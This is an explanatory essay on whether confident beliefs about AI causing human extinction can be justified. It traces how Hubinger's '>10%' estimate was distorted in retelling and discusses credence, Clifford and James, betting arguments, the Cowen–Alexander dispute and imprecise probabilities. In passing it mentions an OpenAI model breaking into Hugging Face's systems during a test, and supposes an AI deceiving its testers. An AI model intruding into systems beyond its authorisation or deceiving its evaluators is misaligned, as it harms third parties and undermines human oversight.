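# What justifies a strong belief about the long-run outcome of AI, and are everyone's beliefs equally justified?

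## What does it mean to call a belief about AI's future justified?

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". (Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values.) He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, an AI company, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

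Such warnings were not new. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) traces them back through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Some people find the idea baseless, and others hold that nobody can know. They all disagree partly about AI and partly about what could justify a confident view of an outcome that has never happened, and whose worst version would leave nobody alive to check whether that view was right. The second question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of belief.

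### The statement and its retellings

In a short post, Hubinger gave his own estimate ("I personally think") that the chance of all humans dying by around September 2036 was "more than 10%". He gave no upper limit, so the estimate fits both 11% and 60%.

Within days, other writers had changed most of this. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an issue of her newsletter, quoted the post word for word, then a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. She may have mixed in the claim in Coxon's post that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also gave the timeframe as "this decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the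 "more than" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards". The condition matters because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance if safeguards are missing, but thinks safeguards might well arrive and work, should give it less than 10% overall.

Other retellings made the event less clear. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* (2026) reported a greater than 10% chance that AI "could pose a species-ending risk", which is the probability of a risk rather than of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) spoke of a "non-zero chance", which is true of nearly anything. Retellings also differed on whose estimate it was. MyJoyOnline's *Anthropic researcher believes more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) exists in two versions. In the fuller one, Hubinger "believes there is" such a chance; in the other, which appears to be earlier because it gives a lower view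 count for the post, he warns that "there is" one. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, credited the 10% to Coxon as well. The computer scientist Cal Newport presented an employee's estimate as a company's threat in the title of his essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), although Anthropic had assigned no official probability to extinction, as Financial Express pointed out in *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

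So anyone who asks whether "the 10% claim" is justified has to say which claim they mean. Reasons that support a 10% chance over a decade might be far too weak to support a 10% chance by 2030.

Such a figure is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Speakers differ in the outcome and the deadline they have in mind. Shendruk defines the term as the probability of extinction and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the 25% he gave Axios was for things going "really, really badly". Hinton's 10 to 20% was for extinction, so a table that lists the two figures together compares probabilities of different outcomes.

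Many critics objected to giving any number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a stated probability leads listeners to assume expertise and evidence that don't exist here, because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) said that the people who trade these figures have no framework for assigning them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued earlier that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves", in an essay they reissued as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026).

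Part of this is a fair complaint about communication. People hear "10%" from the head of a safety team much as they hear a crash rate from an aviation regulator, though the two figures have very different origins. Gold proposes warning people without giving a number. That would avoid the false impression of measurement, but it wouldn't make the underlying belief any better justified. Gold himself writes that "of course AI poses serious risks", which is also a belief about the future and rests on much the same evidence. A reader can't tell from it whether he means one chance in a thousand or one in three.

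### True, justified, worth acting on

Three questions about a belief are easy to run together. Is it true? Is it justified? Should anyone act on it?

Whether a belief is justified depends on the reasons for holding it, so a justified belief can turn out to be false. Suppose a traveller believes that a train will leave at 9:15 because it is on the station timetable, which has been right every day this year. If a signal fails that morning and the train doesn't run, her belief was still justified. A man on the same platform believes that a train will leave at 9:40 because 940 is his lucky number. If the railway happens to send a relief train at 9:40, his belief was true, but he had no good reason for it. The same could happen with beliefs about AI. If disaster comes, that won't show that everyone who predicted it had good reasons, and if the century passes quietly, some of the people who dismissed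 the danger will have been right by luck.

A belief is justified when the person has good grounds for it and holds it because of them. Philosophers disagree about what makes grounds good. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can justify a belief, never its usefulness or the comfort it gives. Reliabilists ask whether the belief came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, as eyesight does in daylight. The September critics used both standards, mostly without separating them. Gold applies the evidentialist standard when he writes that the number has "no evidence behind it", and something closer to the reliabilist standard when he says that no field has a record of predicting extinctions. The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same belief, because a forecaster may have weighed all the relevant evidence carefully but used a method that nobody has tested.

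Much of the public argument was instead about whether the warnings were sincere. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the talk could be "PR and marketing". Big Technology, in *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026), replied that the warnings were likely to cost the companies money and so made very poor marketing. Even if this is right, it does very little to justify the warnings. As the Spanish technology site Xataka explains in *Están jugando con nuestras vidas* (2026), Coxon gave up his financial stake in Anthropic, which shows that he believes his message but leaves open whether it is correct.

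A person can act sensibly on a question he has not settled. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were very high, as he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That calculation may be a reason to do the work, but it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

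### Belief, credence and three kinds of strength

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, as when the traveller believes that her train leaves at 9:15. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone can have a high credence in a claim without believing it outright. A person with one ticket in a lottery of a million may have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose, but if she believed outright that it would, she wouldn't check the draw. In his post, Hubinger expresses a belief that AI *could* kill all humans and a credence above 0.1 that it will do so within ten years.

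Some people may have no credence on this subject. A contributor to *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that most machine-learning researchers have a state of mind well described by a probability of AI catastrophe. On this account, many of them disregard the hypothesis because they see little evidence for it. If so, asking these researchers for a percentage in a survey may partly create the credence that the survey records.

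"Strong belief" has at least three meanings, and a person can have one kind of strength without the others.

An *extreme* credence is close to 0 or 1. Shendruk's list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, above 95%. A person who gives extinction one chance in a million is just as extreme in the other direction.

A *resilient* credence changes little when new evidence arrives. Two people might each be 10% confident that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, because each goes by the frequency so far. One has seen a hundred reds in a thousand draws, and the other has seen one red in ten. If the next ball is red, the first person's credence rises to 10.1% (101 in 1,001) and the second's to 18% (2 in 11). A percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Axios suggests that a p(doom) of 10% inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous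 uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which would make it much more like the second person's 10%.

A belief is strong in a third sense when a person states it *without reservation*. For example, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) states, "No, AI is not poised to extinguish humankind." The column relies on Michael Vermeer, a specialist in technology risks at the research organisation RAND. Yet he and his colleagues had written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", and by the column's own account they thought only that the threats probably should be ruled out. The headline omits the "probably". Hinton, by contrast, called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). His figure is close to Hubinger's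 floor, but he holds it much more tentatively.

Each kind of strength requires a different justification. Near-certainty requires evidence that almost rules out the alternatives. Resilience requires a lot of evidence, whatever probability that evidence supports. Unreserved assertion requires, at least, that the speaker is not hiding doubts that the evidence warrants.

### Why the forecast is so hard to check

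Four obstacles stand between an extinction forecast and the kind of test that a weather forecast gets every morning.

Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent, so forecasters have no past cases to count and no record of getting such cases right. An insurer, by contrast, can count past fires. In the Covid debates, as Gold notes, epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms.

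The horizon is also long. Hubinger's deadline is ten years away, and other forecasts run to 2100. Forecasters can't learn from the results until then, and by that time governments and companies will have made most of the decisions the forecasts were supposed to inform.

Forecasts are also hard to judge when their outcomes are vague. Harford cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert forecasters often escape judgment because nobody can say what would count as being wrong. Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. "Really, really badly" is too vague for that. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, was also too vague when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in "the next few years". Hubinger's forecast is more precise because it specifies the death of all humans within ten years.

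Even a forecast that precise faces a last obstacle, which is that nobody would survive extinction to score it. Harford therefore calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Suppose humanity is still here in September 2036. Someone who had put extinction by then at 10% gave this result a probability of 0.9, and someone who had put it at 0.1% gave it 0.999. Survival then favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9). If the higher estimate had been 95%, the factor would be about 20. Waiting can therefore produce strong evidence against a very high credence, provided that it came with a deadline (the figures in Shendruk's list have none), but nobody would be left to see the evidence against a very low one.

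This problem has partial solutions. Harford describes a forecasting project involving Tetlock that also asks about smaller AI disasters, starting at a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People would survive to count those losses, and we might learn something from them about the larger risks.

Present evidence can bear on a belief about AI's future even though nobody can yet check whether the belief is true. Axios told its readers that the researchers' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but validating and appraising are different. Validating a forecast means finding out whether it came true, while appraising it means asking how well the present evidence supports it. Nobody alive will see whether a new bridge stands for two hundred years, but corrosion tests, load calculations and the fate of similar bridges are all evidence about whether it will. Some claims can't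 be appraised even in this way. For example, nothing that anyone has, or could now get, makes it more or less probable that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head on the morning he died.

The claim about AI is closer to the bridge example, and the critics treat it that way. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, responds to the fear of extinction by pointing out that machines act in the physical world only as far as people let them, and that robots cannot currently do what the scenarios require. He offers these points as evidence. People on the other side cite the OpenAI model that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. Someone may think that either consideration counts for little, but anyone who argues about how much they count already accepts that evidence bears on the question.

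### The parity claim

If nobody can check forecasts about AI in time, everyone's belief about how AI will turn out may be equally justified. People make three versions of this parity claim, some stronger than others.

The weak form of this view is that nobody's estimate is reliable. Hinton's remark means roughly this, as does Big Technology's description of the risk as "completely unquantifiable", with its advice about the staff of AI companies: "don't mistake their confidence for knowledge".

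The middle form is that *no estimate is better than any other*. Xataka comes close to this view when it claims that Hubinger's 10% could just as well be 90% or 0%. Shendruk applies the idea to people and writes that expert guesses are no better than yours or mine.

The strong version of this view is that everyone may believe what they like. None of the September critics went this far, and their own advice contradicts it. Cantrill tells his readers that their incredulity is "warranted" and that they must demand evidence in proportion to the claim, which would make little sense if every belief were acceptable.

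The weak form does not entail the other two. If a room of people guess how many sweets are in a large jar, it may be that nobody's guess is reliable, but a guess of eleven is still worse than a guess of nine hundred if anyone can see more than eleven sweets through the glass. The middle form does not entail the strong one either. Beliefs about AI might all be equally justified because none of them is justified at all, and then the right response would be to give them up. Getting from "nobody knows" to "my view is as good as yours" therefore requires a further argument.

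## Can a person avoid having a belief about it?

Someone who concludes that no view of AI's future is justified may decide to hold none. Philosophers have long debated whether that is possible, usually with belief in God as the example. Some have argued that refusing to decide is itself a decision. Others have argued that people's choices reveal how confident they are, even if they say they have no opinion.

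### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician William Clifford made the classic argument for holding no belief on thin evidence in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. He imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. People had suggested to the owner that it might not be seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. He reminded himself that the ship had survived many voyages, put his trust in Providence, and talked himself into a sincere belief that it was safe. It sank with everyone aboard, and he collected the insurance.

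Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths, however sincere his belief, because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since the outcome had no bearing on how he came by his belief. Clifford drew a general rule from this: "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, describes the rule as a moralised version of evidentialism. An evidentialist thinks that the owner's belief was unjustified, and Clifford adds that holding it wronged other people.

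The owner's reasoning resembles the argument that humanity has survived every previous technology and will survive this one. But Clifford's rule also applies to alarm. In his other example, islanders publicly accuse a religious minority of stealing children, and an inquiry clears the accused using evidence that the accusers could easily have found. Clifford thinks the accusers would have been just as blameworthy if a later inquiry had proved them right.

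Clifford wrote that a man too busy for the long study a question requires "should have no time to believe". Most people have not studied AI at any length, so by this standard they should have no belief about how it will turn out.

Clifford thought that people often have a duty to act on probabilities even when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, partly because acting and watching the results is how they get better evidence. The shipowner could have paid for the overhaul without first deciding that the ship was unsound.

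### James's forced options

The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* in 1896. He pointed out that a person who wants knowledge has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

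James argued that our "passional nature", by which he meant our hopes, fears and sympathies, may decide between two hypotheses only when evidence and reasoning cannot settle the choice. The choice must also be *live*, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities; *forced*, meaning that the person cannot avoid choosing; and *momentous*, meaning that the stakes are high, the opportunity won't come again, and the decision can't be undone.

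Is the choice between believing and disbelieving that AI will kill everyone of this kind?

Human extinction from AI strikes some people as a real possibility and others as absurd. In William James's terms, the hypothesis is live for the first group and dead for the second. He thought that fear, partisanship or the opinions of one's social circle often make a hypothesis dead for someone, so these reactions are no guide to how well the evidence supports it.

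The choice of what to believe about the long-run outcome of AI usually isn't momentous, even though the outcome itself is, since nobody could undo extinction. Most people can change their minds later, and their belief will have very little effect on the future of AI. The choice might be momentous for the head of an AI company who is about to act on her belief in a way that nobody could reverse.

The remaining condition, that the choice be forced, is the hardest for this choice to meet. AI will either kill everyone or it won't, but it doesn't follow that a person must believe one or the other. James said that "call my theory true or call it false" is an avoidable choice, because the listener may decline to judge. He contrasted it with "accept this truth or go without it", which nobody can avoid. But any claim can be put in that form, including the claim that Caesar had an even number of hairs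 on the morning he died, and a person loses nothing by having no belief about that.

James's argument against staying undecided about religion doesn't carry over to AI. He argued that if religion is true, believers gain a good in this life *by believing*, and the undecided miss it just as surely as atheists do. He compared the undecided person to a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is sure she will turn out to be an angel. But if AI is dangerous, people need protection, which comes from what they do. A legislator who votes for safety testing because she is unsure does as much good as one who votes for it out of conviction.

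The vote is what is forced. A set of Princeton lecture notes on James, also titled *The Will to Believe*, makes the point that a choice of the form "do X now or don't" is always forced, because declining amounts to not doing X.

A partial exception is the case where believing something helps to make it true. James observed that a few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on each other, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else stands up. If each passenger believed the others would stand up too, they all would, and nobody would try to rob trains. Perhaps international limits on AI are similar, and governments would keep to them only if each trusted the others to do the same. That might give someone a reason to believe the limits will hold before there is enough evidence that they will, but not a reason to believe anything about how dangerous AI is without them.

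James defended a *right* to believe at one's own risk. He said explicitly that people may wait if they want to, and he asked believers and doubters not to issue vetoes to each other. He did write that our passional nature "must" decide such questions, but he meant that leaving a question open is also a decision our feelings make, with its own risk of missing the truth. He did not show, as people sometimes think, that everyone has to choose a side.

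### Suspending judgment and fifty-fifty

Clifford recommends suspending judgment where the evidence is insufficient, which is more than having no belief. Someone who has never heard of AI neither believes nor disbelieves that it will kill everyone, but she hasn't suspended judgment, because she has never considered the question. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended judgment* that suspending judgment is, or at least involves, an attitude in its own right.

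Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, adds that suspending judgment is an attitude toward a question, as curiosity is, whereas belief is an attitude toward a statement. One of her arguments is that people can suspend judgment about a question even if they can't think of all its possible answers. A person with no concept of sulphur can't consider whether the earth's core is made of it, but she can still suspend judgment about what the core is made of. Similarly, someone can suspend judgment about how AI will turn out without being able to list the ways it might. Assigning probabilities to the outcomes does require a list, though its last item can be "anything else".

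Friedman also thinks that someone who suspends judgment retains some interest in the answer. McGrath disagrees in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, and Friedman quotes his example of a person who finds the present evidence too messy, drops the inquiry, and plans to return to it next year, when better evidence may be available. Friedman replies that a person can be curious about a question without currently investigating it. People often say that nobody can know how AI will turn out, so there is no point in thinking about it. If someone who says this has lost all interest in the answer, he has not suspended judgment on Friedman's account.

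Someone who turns "I have no idea" into equal credences will get different credences depending on how the possible answers are divided. Suppose she has no idea whether AI will kill everyone this century, so she gives *yes* and *no* a credence of 50% each. A friend then asks whether AI will kill everyone, leave people alive but worse off, or leave them alive and no worse off. She has no idea about this either, so she gives each answer a third. Her credence in extinction has fallen from 50% to 33%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

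She could try to avoid this by answering "fifty-fifty" about each of the three outcomes, but then her credences add up to 150%. Or she could insist on the original division into *yes* and *no*, but her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer it. Suspending judgment avoids the problem, because she can do so on both versions of the question without contradicting herself. A credence of 50% is a definite opinion, and like any other it needs support, such as knowing that the coin she is about to toss is fair.

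A person can also have a definite credence and still suspend judgment. For example, a lottery player who is almost certain that her ticket will lose, but doesn't believe it outright, may be suspending judgment. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) describes a view on which suspending judgment is just having any precise credence between 0 and 1. This view seems too broad, since it implies that a person who gives extinction a 95% probability has suspended judgment about it. Friedman rejects the view, although the 2022 paper criticizes one of her arguments against it.

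So someone who says she has no belief about AI's long-run outcome may well be right, even if she has a credence. The next argument is meant to show that she does have one.

### The betting argument

In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that we can measure people's degrees of belief by the odds at which they would accept a bet (Ramsey, 1931). The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and equated degrees of belief with those odds. On this view, if you would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, your degree of belief in rain is 0.3.

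Credences measured in this way have to be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. She is willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so if she buys both, she pays $1.02, collects $1 and loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

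The person who answered "fifty-fifty" about each of three outcomes does worse, because she pays $1.50 for three tickets, of which exactly one will pay $1. If she had given each outcome 20%, a bookmaker could buy the three tickets from her for 60 cents in total, and she would have to pay out $1 on the winner. She is safe from a Dutch book only if her credences in the three outcomes add up to 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a converse theorem shows that if someone's credences obey the rules of probability, no set of bets at the odds they imply can guarantee her a loss.

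The Dutch book argument concerns how a person's credences should fit together if they have any, and it doesn't prove that everyone has them. Anyone can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The encyclopedia also suggests that, for people who have no idea whether some complicated statement is a truth of logic, it may be more reasonable to adopt no particular level of confidence than to be fully confident. The argument doesn't favour either side in the dispute about AI. Someone who gives extinction 95% and survival 5% is safe from a Dutch book, and so is someone who gives extinction one chance in a million and survival the rest.

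Bets on extinction are also useless for measuring credence, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Even a person who was sure that AI would kill everyone should pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if it does.

But people can't always refuse to choose, and choices about precautions work much like bets. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly avert the loss of 100 units that a disaster would cause. Someone who maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up, and chooses the action with the best total. If she gives the disaster a probability of *p* without the precaution, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, while the precaution costs 1 for certain. She will take the precaution if *p* is above 1%, refuse it if *p* is below 1%, and be indifferent at exactly 1%.

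So if she refuses, she seems to have a credence after all, of at most 1%. She has acted just like someone who thinks the disaster very unlikely, even if she says she has no opinion about it.

Her refusal gives us only an upper bound on her credence. People with credences of 0.9% and one in a billion would both refuse, and people with credences of 2% and 95% would both accept. More choices could narrow the range. If she takes the precaution at a price of 1 but refuses it at a price of 5, her credence is between 1% and 5%. The bound also depends on how well she thinks the precaution works. If she thinks it has only an even chance of averting the loss, she will refuse it at a price of 1 whenever her credence is below 2%.

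Even these bounds hold only if she maximises expected value, and people often don't. Suppose a homeowner knows that her $200,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Her expected loss is $200, but she pays $300 for insurance because she couldn't cope with losing the house. If we assumed she was maximising the expected value of her money, we would wrongly infer that she put the chance of a fire at 0.15% or more. People also refuse precautions for reasons unrelated to probability, such as being short of money or objecting that the precaution would restrict people's freedom.

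Ramsey seems to have seen that the measurement depends on a theory of choice. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of his earlier paper. He instead treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency under the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, where utility is how much they value each outcome. If a person doesn't act that way, we can't simply read a credence off her choices.

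### Cowen and Alexander

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for agnosticism about AI in a blog post of 27 March 2023, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that nobody at the beginning of the printing press really knew what changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He argued that people are bad at predicting even the medium-term results of radical new technologies. So when someone predicts a high risk of extinction from AI, Cowen thinks it is a mistake to argue back on the same terms. He wrote, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely."

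He also suspected that thinking about the question at length biases people towards pessimism, because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a society would adapt and hold together. He wrote that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine, and that "we should take the plunge".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%, so he too thought that things would probably turn out well, but he objected to the inference. He wrote that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring.

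Cowen doesn't make this inference in his post. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, but he doesn't derive this from the future being unpredictable. He also supports work on alignment and had helped to fund some of it, which would be strange if he thought that ignorance guaranteed safety. He raises an obvious objection himself when he asks whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain about its ability to land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because Americans' long period of stability is ending anyway. In his view, AI at least offers large benefits, including help against other existential risks, and if America held back it might face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Alexander quotes the post at length but omits both the sentence about radical agnosticism and the passage about the plane.

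Cowen discounts each particular scenario, but many different scenarios could end in extinction. Any specific hand of thirteen cards is very improbable, yet about 70% of hands contain at least one ace. Suppose the future of AI could go in 200 specific ways, each with a probability of 0.5%. If 20 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 10%, and if 100 of them do, it is 50%. Each of the 200 is "pretty unlikely" in both cases. Cowen argues that each scenario is unlikely and then calls existential risk as a whole a distant possibility, but nothing he says about unpredictability supports that step.

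Alexander came close to this criticism. One of his guesses was that Cowen meant extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities, so its chance is 1%. He replied that this reasoning works only if the possibilities are equally specific and equally likely. But his own rule for complete ignorance has the same fault. He wrote that if you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should say 50%. That treats *yes* and *no* as equally likely. Someone who knew only that every bloxor is greeblic, mooblic or zooblic could as easily say a third.

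His better point, which doesn't depend on the 50% rule, is that "distant" means improbable, and someone who calls an outcome improbable needs a reason other than not knowing what will happen. Cowen does offer a reason when he says that fire and the printing press turned out well on balance. People can argue about how strong that evidence is, but in offering it he is no longer being agnostic about AI. According to the description of an EconTalk episode, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued two months later that the people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case. Perhaps they do, but if their case fails, it doesn't follow that extinction is improbable. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it could.

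Cowen's advice to take the plunge also depends on a rough view of the odds. If he thought AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone, he would hardly recommend the plunge for the sake of cheaper intelligence and a longer period of American leadership. Even if the old stability is over, governments can still choose between faster and slower ways forward. Cowen prefers the faster way partly because he predicts that international cooperation won't happen.

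### What a choice requires

How much of a view someone needs depends on what she has to decide. A retired teacher who is curious about AI but has no decision to make about it can suspend judgment indefinitely. A minister considering an AI safety bill can't avoid choosing, since putting the bill aside leaves the law as it is. If she wants to choose by weighing the risk against the bill's drawbacks, she needs some idea of whether the risk is large enough to justify the bill. That idea can be very rough, and "more than one in a thousand" might be enough.

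People who say they have no idea can often still compare the risk with a known chance. We might ask them whether they think AI is more likely to kill everyone this century than a fair coin is to land heads ten times in a row (about one in a thousand). If they can't say, we might ask about twenty heads in a row (about one in a million) or a single toss. Anyone who can answer one of these questions has a rough credence. Some people might honestly have no answer to any of them, and neither Ramsey's argument nor the Dutch book shows that they must be mistaken about their own minds. But they will then have to make their choices about AI on some basis other than how likely disaster is.

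A person can make such a choice without conviction. The minister can vote for the bill while thinking that the disaster probably won't happen, or against it while admitting that it might. Clifford's shipowner likewise had to either overhaul the ship or send it out as it was, but he didn't have to be sure that it was safe.

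## Does the belief have to be a single number?

A person might think AI is more likely to kill everyone than a fair coin is to land heads ten times in a row, yet be unable to say how much more likely. Either she hasn't finished thinking, or the evidence doesn't support a more precise belief. Two economists published books in 1921 that are relevant to which explanation is right.

Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. He used "risk" for a chance that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting past cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for a chance that nobody can measure in either way, such as the chance that a new kind of business will succeed. Extinction caused by AI is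 uncertain in this sense.

John Maynard Keynes doubted in *A Treatise on Probability* that every probability has a numerical value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probabilities, he thought that people can rank some pairs of probabilities without measuring the difference, and that they can't rank other pairs at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes a later passage in which Keynes wrote that for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time or the obsolescence of a new invention, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

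Keynes explained in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", as *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes. Scott Alexander accused Tyler Cowen of confusing the two.

Keynes also distinguished the probability of a claim from the *weight* of the evidence about it. New relevant evidence may make the claim more or less probable, but either way we have "a more substantial basis" for our conclusion. A single percentage gives the probability but not the weight.

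### Two people at 10%

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, each give a different rocket a 10% chance of failing on its next launch. Ana has the records of 10 launches of her rocket, one of which failed. Ben has the records of 1,000 launches of his, 100 of which failed.

Statisticians often describe opinions like these with a Beta distribution, which is a curve over all the failure rates that a rocket might have. Its two parameters work like counts of failures and successes, so Ana's opinion is Beta(1, 9) and Ben's is Beta(100, 900). To find the chance that the next launch fails, we divide the failures by the total, which gives 10% for both. (If Ana already knew something about similar rockets, she could add that knowledge as extra counts.)

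If the next launch fails, each engineer adds one to the count of failures, as in the earlier urn example. Ana's credence in another failure rises to 18% and Ben's to 10.1%. If the next ten launches all succeed instead, Ana's falls to 5% and Ben's to 9.9%. Ana's curve is also much wider than Ben's. She should be 90% confident that her rocket's true failure rate is between about 0.6% and 28%, whereas Ben's range is about 8.5% to 11.6%.

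The difference in resilience affects what they should do. Both should decline a precaution that costs 12 units and would avert a loss of 100, because their expected loss without it is 10. But one more failure would raise Ana's expected loss to 18, so she should then take the precaution, while Ben should still decline it. Ana therefore has a reason to pay for a test launch before she decides, and Ben doesn't.

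Low resilience doesn't always come from knowing little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which involves three tennis matches. You know that the players in match A are equally good, you have never heard of the players in match B, and you know that one player in match C is far better than the other, but not which. In each match, you might be 50% confident that the player who serves first will win. The first few games would hardly change your confidence in match A, but they would move it close to 0% or 100% in match C, even though you knew more about match C than match B at the start. Someone who thinks that aligning AI will turn out to be either easy or impossible, and has no idea which, is in much the same position as you are before match C.

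A p(doom) isn't based on counts, as Ana's and Ben's numbers are, but we can still ask how far a particular piece of news would move it. Two people who both say 10% have very different beliefs if learning that an AI system had deceived its testers would move one of them to 40% and the other to 11%.

### A range instead of a number

Ana's curve is wide, but it still gives her a single credence in a failure. The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce have argued that some evidence is too thin or too ambiguous to support a single credence. Elga, who disagrees with them, illustrates their point well with an example. A stranger on the street starts taking things out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next will be toothpaste?

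A single number like 18%, 54% or 91% seems arbitrary. Levi and Joyce would allow you to have an imprecise credence instead, such as a range from 10% to 80%. In their view, even someone who reasoned perfectly and knew their own mind should have a range, given the same evidence.

Strictly, an imprecise credence is a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The person's view is whatever the members agree on, and each member updates separately on new evidence.

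Having little evidence doesn't always mean you should use a range. Elga points out that you know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but you should clearly be very close to 50% confident that it was. Even and odd are symmetric possibilities, whereas the question of whether AI will kill everyone has no such symmetry.

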